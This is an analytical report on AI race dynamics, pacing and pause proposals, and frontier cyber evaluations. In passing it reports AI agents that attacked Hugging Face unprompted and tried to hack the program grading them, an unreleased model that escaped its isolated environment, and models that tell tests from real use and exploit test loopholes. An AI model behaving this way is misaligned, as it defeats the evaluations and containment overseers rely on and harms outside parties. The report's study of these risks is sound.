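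Some of Anthropic's staff are closer to MIRI on this point than the company's public image suggests. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that there is a greater than 10% chance AI kills everyone within ten years, and his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to have such a plan.

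Hubinger's estimate is personal, but his account of the research is harder to dismiss because he runs it. After five years at or near the frontier, the company that says safety research needs frontier models has not solved the main problem. Its supporters could answer that the problem is hard and that outsiders have not solved it either. But the case for joining the race depends on *q* being well below *p*, and a company without a plan can't be confident of that.

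### A competitor, its staff and its investors

*Core views* acknowledges that safety-motivated research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Because of this risk, Anthropic used the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is evidence for the fifth premise, since the company gave up an early start in the market.

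Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed to not pushing the frontier, though it now does push it. If Anthropic broke a promise, he counts that against its future promises, but he thinks it is different if the company had only stated a sincere reluctance that it later overcame. The distinction matters little for the pace of the race, because rivals respond to the models Anthropic releases. Carlsmith also concedes that Anthropic's researchers helped accelerate AI before the company existed, for example through Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT models.

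Carlsmith still believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He feels worse about the world's prospects when he imagines the industry without it. He warns that this comparison is easy to get wrong, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, perhaps in governments, non-profits or other AI companies. So many safety researchers now work at Anthropic that they may think too alike or hesitate to criticise it. Carlsmith joined the company anyway, which gives him an interest in the answer, although in his essay he criticises it more harshly than most outsiders do.

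Coxon's career shows how a reputation for safety can attract people to capability work. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because Anthropic had a reputation for putting safety first. His move between competitors did not necessarily speed up the race as a whole. A reputation for safety would speed it up if it recruited people who would otherwise have refused to build frontier models, but nobody seems to have counted them.

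The other concern is money. MPR News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic said recently that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complains in notes on *Core views* that the document hardly discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees will all face strong pressure to accelerate, so the claim that they will resist it needs a long defence, which *Core views* does not offer.

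In an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Coxon said he had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had worked there for only four months and left before any of his shares vested. His charge is therefore mainly a prediction about how competition will affect a company that he thinks understands the risks well. In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he says Anthropic's staff feel they must get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

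Carlsmith, too, is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it accepting crippling commercial losses. He expects more from what a frontier company can do at moderate cost, such as publishing alignment research, demonstrating frightening behaviour in its own models and supporting good regulation.

### Have rivals copied its practices?

The most likely example of a practice that developers copied from one another is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic announced in *Core views* that it planned to make such commitments.

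| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic announces its plan |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish similar policies |

Rivals may have copied Anthropic, since their policies came later and share its basic design, in which stronger capabilities trigger stronger safeguards. But ARC Evals, an outside evaluator now called METR, helped develop that design and promoted it to other companies. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. OpenAI might have written its framework in response to ARC Evals or the government, or because its own staff had similar worries.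 The dates cannot show which explanation is right, but internal records or testimony from the people who wrote the later policies could.

Adopting another developer's safety policy also does not guarantee the same behaviour. Carlsmith reports complaints that Anthropic quietly weakened commitments in its policy, including a security requirement. He has not looked into them in detail and thinks the changes may have been reasonable, but he thinks companies' freedom to revise such policies limits how far anyone can rely on them, especially as competition grows. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Rivals that follow Anthropic's lead may also loosen their policies.

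Safeguards against biological weapons are a more demanding test because they cost money to run. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make such a weapon. Amodei says they make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users in some models. Some other companies now use classifiers and others do not, and he fears that companies will drop them to save money. But OpenAI had already announced a monitor for dangerous biological requests to its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025. Several developers were reaching the same dangerous level of capability at about the same time, so they had reason to add similar protection without copying anyone.

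The evidence on policy influence is also mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks, and both passed. The company had pressed for the rules to exempt smaller developers, and neither law applies to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But Amodei says American policymakers have largely rejected the company's advice on the measures he considers most important, including tight controls on chip exports.

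## Two rival views: accelerate everything, or slow the frontier

A cautious company at the frontier still has to move at roughly its rivals' pace. Accelerationists want everyone to go faster, because they expect wide access to powerful AI to protect people better than caution does. Advocates of a slowdown want all frontier companies to slow down, because they think defences take time to build and no single company can provide that time by slowing down alone.

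### The case for speed

The e/acc movement (short for "effective accelerationism") began in 2022 with online posts by pseudonymous authors. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In the early posts, the authors drew on thermodynamics to claim that systems that capture and use more energy tend to survive and spread. They counted markets and technology among these systems and concluded that people should help them grow. Even if that tendency exists, it doesn't follow that the result is good for people, or that defences will arrive before attacks.

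The investor Marc Andreessen made a more practical case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023). He credits technology and markets with most of humanity's material progress and expects AI to prevent deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He therefore argues that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he compares to murder.

People who want to slow AI down can also feel the harm of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The two sides therefore disagree about whether slowing down justifies that harm.

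Accelerationists also argue that speed could protect people from AI itself. If everyone can use a powerful model, many defenders can look for weaknesses at once, including people no company would think to vet. Businesses that fear attacks will pay for protection, and competing firms will supply it. If a few companies or governments decide who may use the best tools, they gain power over everyone else. In another 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen urged governments to work with companies to use AI for defence, and warned that large developers that ask for strict rules may want protection from competitors.

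Some of their opponents accept the point about power. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The claim about markets is weaker because, as Nielsen argued, companies have little reason to pay for protection when the harm falls on somebody else.

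### Open-weight release as a defence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open-weight models in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He thought closed models offer less protection than they seem to, because hostile states are good at espionage and could steal them. He also argued that if large institutions and criminals have the same model, the institutions can keep the criminals in check by running it on a larger scale, since they have more computing power than most criminals. He expected outsiders to find faults in an open model that its maker had missed.

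Open-weight models have practical advantages for defenders too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and it can adapt the model to its own systems. Nobody can later cut off the hospital's access or raise the price.

The benefit of wide access depends on how many new defenders it brings in. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who checks a neglected piece of software with an AI tool has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw in a given month. If five defenders check it, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If 200 check it, the chance is about 98%, compared with 18% for ten attackers using the same tool. But if the release gives the tool to ten attackers and brings in no new defenders, the attackers are more likely than the original five defenders to find the flaw. These figures assume that each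 search is independent. In practice, people who use the same model will often miss the same flaws, so 200 searchers would add less than the figures suggest.

After defenders find a flaw, they also have to fix it, and organisations have to install the fix. Many install updates slowly, which gives attackers time to exploit flaws that a patch has revealed. An open release gives those attackers the model on the same day as everyone else, and may therefore leave slow organisations worse off even if defenders find every flaw first.

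The other objection is that nobody can undo an open release. Suppose a developer thinks a model has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If six months of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, because the developer would never release the harmful model. This gain depends entirely on what the tests reveal. If they reveal nothing, the developer faces the same odds six months later, with a smaller benefit.

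Accelerationists can reply that restriction rarely keeps a capability from attackers for long, since others copy, steal or rebuild it. Meanwhile, small organisations go without, because a trusted-access programme is more likely to include a bank than a village clinic. AI can also speed up the slow part of defence by writing, testing and installing patches. This works well for phones and web browsers, which mostly update themselves, but much less well for a hospital scanner whose maker no longer issues updates. Nothing comparable exists for protecting people from a new virus. The case for open release is therefore strongest where defenders can act quickly on what they find, which is a reason to judge releases by capability instead of applying one rule to all of them.

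### Would a faster race be a safer one?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed, focusing more on governments than on markets, in "Racing Toward Clarity," a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many domains. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that their rivals are making progress but can't tell how much.

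Kreps builds on Jervis, whose 1978 article also gave rise to the study of the offence–defence balance. Jervis described a "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe. A government that cannot tell whether a rival's new system is for attack or defence will assume the worst and arm itself. The rival does the same, and either may strike before it falls behind. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because spies can count missiles more easily than they can see progress in private code and data.

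Faster development would leave less time for such mistakes. Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rivals ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Kreps's argument depends heavily on the assumption that governments and competing companies can see test results, the computing power developers use, and other signs of progress. A fast race in secret would shorten the uncertain period but make each month of it more uncertain. She accepts that a state may lose an advantage if it opens up while its rival stays secret. She also expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, predicts in the next chapter that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.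 If he is even roughly right, acceleration could shorten the uncertain period only slightly.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it tempts developers to cut corners. Outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks with a new model before release, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He acknowledges that better safety procedures explain part of the change. Even so, the change is direct evidence of how AI companies behave under competition, while Kreps relies on an analogy with nuclear rivals.

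Accelerationists could accept a division of labour that arises through the market. Security firms could specialise in finding attacks, governments could pay them to protect public services, and open-weight developers could supply the firms with tools. Accelerationists would object if those working on defence could also stop other developers, for example by refusing to approve a new model.

### Time as the scarce input

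Advocates of a slowdown think defenders lack time more than tools. Faster AI can find flaws sooner, but people still have to agree on repairs, check that they work and persuade others to adopt them. If these steps stay slow while capabilities accelerate, the unprotected period grows.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

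They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, which helps explain why so many senior people could sign, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories' personal comments differ more than the joint text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow the race, while John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The signatures show support for having the option to slow down, but not how many signatories would use it.

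Amodei went further in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

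A slowdown helps only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, so he thinks an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

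1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

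Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella as supporters, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

Musk's support was heavily qualified. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use. Doing so would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not deal with models that cause harm inside the company or escape from it. It would also widen the gap between the capabilities developers have and those available to outside defenders.

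### How a speed limit would work

That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before release. Government or licensed testers could block the model at any of these stages. The law would also require embedded evaluators and bar developers from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

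The remaining proposal is a waiting period before developers may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now and may lengthen the period later.

Suppose such a limit requires a wait of *w* days before each model builds its successor, which takes another *b* days, so a generation takes *b* + *w* days. If *b* is 120, a 14-day wait makes each generation 12% longer and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI reduced *b* to 10, even the 14-day wait would more than double the length of a generation. If building took no time, a 14-day wait would still allow no more than 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four.

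So the 14-day limit would cause little delay at today's speeds but much more under runaway self-improvement. The real delay would be shorter than calculated, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait. The limit doesn't restrict how much each generation improves on the last, so Amodei's plan also needs the capability thresholds.

Thresholds require a way to measure capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. But developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which trains them by trial and error. This could make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing its perplexity, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the capability that worries defenders most.

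### Pacing, pausing and halting

People often use "pause" for any attempt to slow AI, but the proposals differ in what they stop and for how long.

| Proposal | What developers do | When normal work resumes | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Keep working, with limits on how fast capabilities rise | It never fully stops | Amodei; the July signatories want the tools for it |
| Conditional pause | Stop a particular activity, such as training or release | When they meet a stated condition | OpenAI, at agreed capability thresholds |
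| Halt | Stop all work on more capable frontier models | At no fixed date | Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI, through an international ban |

In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car. He compares pacing to choosing not to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless the driver can turn the engine off.

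In practice, companies combine pacing with conditional pauses. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. These decisions show that a leading company can pause part of its work and still compete, but not that it would accept a pause lasting years.

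Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, which would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would still refuse, and complains that he never explains why he thinks safe development is possible or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Those questions matter more to the choice between pacing and a halt than whether China would agree.

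### Rivals abroad and a reluctant president

According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, but that lead is too short to provide it if Chinese developers continue at full speed. He therefore needs either their agreement or a longer lead, and he wants both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, besides the chip controls he already favoured, he wants to protect American models from theft and unauthorised copying.

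These restrictions make agreement harder, since he wants China to join a speed limit but also wants to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Other critics think Amodei overstates the problem. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially because China would find it harder to push the frontier forward than to follow. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. A small advantage in AI models might not turn into military dominance, which also depends on things like factories, energy and alliances. If that is right, the United States can safely slow down for longer than Amodei proposes.

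Amodei offers a more limited bargain. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes him arguing that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, which he compares to Cold War limits on missiles. He thinks governments could more easily agree to ban narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, and then perhaps to test models before release. Inspectors could count missiles, but Kreps points out that developers can copy code, hide it or reveal only part of it.

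The American government is a more immediate obstacle. Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and, by Alberto's account, said that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's second step needs government support for some forms of coordination between competitors, and his third needs American diplomats. His first step can go ahead without the president, and Amodei notes that a later White House accord encouraged similar evaluators across the industry. But Mowshowitz finds that companies have not given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

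### Who gains from a slowdown?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) raised a similar objection in June, when Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. It argued that a pause is convenient for a company that already earns billions of dollars and would keep earning them while its competitors waited.

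The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic has put itself at some disadvantage by delaying its next model six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and for companies only a few months apart it plausibly is. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will hurt the company in the long run. A company can also benefit from a rule that is good for everyone else.

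Some sceptics doubt that there is anything to slow. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement gave no real cause for concern, because progress might or might not speed up. But in November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This is evidence that AI has sped up AI research at one company, though a near-doubling is far from a runaway process.

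### What defenders lose by waiting

Amodei accepts that the same AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during this period, and its models did much of the finding. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests how much defensive work a capable model can do. Pausing general release also keeps new models from outside defenders unless Anthropic gives them separate access. If a less careful competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, those defenders will face stronger attacks without having had time to prepare.

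Anthropic's waiting period avoids part of this loss because it exempts safety and security work. It divides the work by time and puts defence first. For the first 14 days, staff may use a new model to find and fix weaknesses but not to make future models more capable.

Anthropic has moved people in the same direction. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff had already left its main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior capability leads. These moves are further evidence that the two kinds of work use similar skills, which also means the company can move people back if competition becomes fiercer.

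Supporters of pacing see a division of labour as useful if the people looking for dangers can delay the people building the models. Adding defenders would not satisfy them if capability work continued at full speed. Supporters of a halt would accept only the defensive work. Researchers would look for weaknesses in existing models and ordinary software, but nobody would train a more capable model.

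## Can finding attacks be separated from building capabilities?

Supporters of a halt would let the search for weaknesses continue without newer models, while safety-focused frontier developers think the search requires them. This is the first factual question on which they disagree.

To separate finding attacks from building capabilities, attack finders would have to avoid making AI systems more capable, since otherwise money for defence would also speed up the race. They would also have to work without building their own frontier models. An outside team might meet only one of these conditions. It might find many attacks but also teach developers how to build better models, or it might add nothing to capabilities but miss the most dangerous attacks because it can't use the models needed to find them.

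### Does safety work make models more capable?

The best-known dispute about this is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017 to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. It also made the models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

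Critics concluded that safety researchers had helped start the commercial race. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied in January 2023 that simpler techniques worked nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that researchers would have struggled to study harder alignment problems without a basic solution to build on. The dispute remained a matter of judgement because nobody can test how chatbots would have developed without RLHF.

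Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, distrusted this kind of argument and tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They show how easily one can argue either way. For example, training a model to satisfy people's preferences might affect only its goals, not its abilities. But people prefer clever assistants, so the same training might make it cleverer.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its "capabilities score". For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capabilities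 score and by benchmark result, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
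| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity part | −86.0% |

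For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The correlations show that more capable models do better on many safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. A researcher might make a model more truthful without improving its other abilities. But the finding matters to funders of defensive work, because if they reward high scores on a safety benchmark that tracks general capability, they will end up rewarding capability work.

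Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how this can happen. Suppose model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right, while model B assigns 95% and gets 90% right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score, where lower is better, can be split into the squared gap between confidence and accuracy plus *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. A scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. B scores 0.05² + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0925, which is better despite its worse calibration because B is right more often. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation with accuracy of 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for a measure based only on the gap.

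The rows with low or negative correlations better support the idea that finding attacks can be separated from building capabilities. Larger models did not resist jailbreaks better, so researchers who find and close those attacks were making improvements that scale alone would not have produced. The result for cyberattack knowledge follows partly from the benchmark's design, which counts knowledge as failure. Ren and colleagues also left out several areas that lacked established benchmarks, including the detection of hidden behaviour planted during training. Their models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers may not hold for current models, whose developers have since added new safeguards.

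Attack finders could still advance capabilities in another way, by publishing benchmarks. Ren and colleagues point out that a benchmark acts as an implicit competition, because developers want their models to score well. An evaluator that publishes a realistic hacking test gives developers a target to train on. It can keep the test private, but then other researchers have trouble checking its results.

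### A skill that nobody trained for

The stronger evidence from 2026 is for the opposite effect, that building capabilities improves attack finding. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone, and say the same improvements made the model better at patching.

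Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since patched them. When Anthropic's researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap, which favoured defenders, had largely closed in Mythos Preview.

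The claim about training comes from the company that sells the model, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. "Not explicitly" also allows for indirect training, since Anthropic certainly trains its models to write and debug code, and those skills carry over to hacking. But the claim is plausible, because Ren and colleagues had found that knowledge useful for cyberattacks correlated strongly with general capability across models from many developers.

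If Anthropic is right, training a model to program better also makes it better at hacking, even if the developer leaves security work to others. Building capabilities therefore can't be strictly separated from finding attacks, because the developer creates a new danger and needs to find out how well the model can hack before releasing it.

Asking a finished model to search a program for flaws doesn't change the model. Attack finding adds to capabilities only if the developer uses records of successful attacks to train the next model. An outside team could refuse to hand over those records or insist on a contract that forbids such training. A developer's own security team would have to keep useful data from colleagues, which is harder. So separate organisations have some value, even though the underlying skills are the same.

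### What outsiders can do with access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 without building a frontier model. Its staff write exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. They also build "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

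In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers there, so the test didn't properly measure its skill with the equipment.

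AISI itself acknowledges limits to these results. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that it can attack small, poorly defended networks once it is inside, but not that it could beat a well-defended company. AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process, and performance was still rising at the cap. Three successes in ten attempts are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month after the launch, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Chance could explain the difference on the first range, but no model had finished the industrial range before.

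AISI supplied the expertise and the tests, but it could not have obtained these results without Anthropic, because Mythos Preview was not for sale to the public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also depended on Anthropic for access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that on one CAISI test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. CAISI could have bought access to the other two models. But their public versions restrict risky cyber uses, so a tester without trusted access may measure the restrictions as much as the models' skill.

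METR's work on AI research depends even more on developers. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding concerns work inside the company, which nobody can observe by querying a chatbot.

In all these cases, the developer can decide which version of a model an evaluator sees, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, so in most places a developer that dislikes an evaluator can decline. They also report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This gives evaluators another reason to want access to a model's internals, which only the developer can grant.

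AISI did not have to build Mythos Preview to test it, but it needed the developer's permission, so the case for safety-focused developers still partly holds.

### What outsiders do without it

Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to a small group of large American technology firms through Project Glasswing also left outside attack finders with only public AI models, while the firms' own security teams had Mythos. Many large software companies pay outside researchers for each valid flaw they report, and about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024.

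Mosk followed researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' software. After the launch, they reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they could still find flaws, but they apparently had more trouble finding them before an insider with a better model did.

The figures cover only disclosed flaws, and some researchers may have found the same flaws too late to get credit. Even so, they are evidence that people without the newest model can still find useful attacks, particularly in software that the model's users have not yet searched. The market roughly divided the work without anyone planning it, with insiders searching the largest firms' code and outsiders moving to everyone else's. That probably suits smaller companies, at least until attackers get models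 as good as Mythos. After that, the outside researchers will have weaker tools than the attackers.

### Screening DNA orders with public tools

A project led by Microsoft shows how far finding attacks can be separated from building capabilities. Scientists can order custom DNA from manufacturers, and many use it to make proteins. To stop customers from obtaining toxins or parts of viruses, manufacturers use screening software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In late 2023, the project's researchers began to ask whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software would miss it.

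Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues found gaps in biosecurity screening without training a frontier model. Their 2025 paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source protein design software that anyone could already get. They generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through the screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants. The tools' makers then patched their software. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work.

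The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knew how many of the variants would have worked. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory with variants of harmless proteins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Many variants looked right in the predictions but did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening, and that checking the results took considerable time, skill and money. The original screening gap was real, but less dangerous than the computer results alone might suggest.

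The team borrowed its method of handling the findings from cybersecurity. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and published only after the patches were widely in use. Some people they consulted wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others feared that publication would help attackers.

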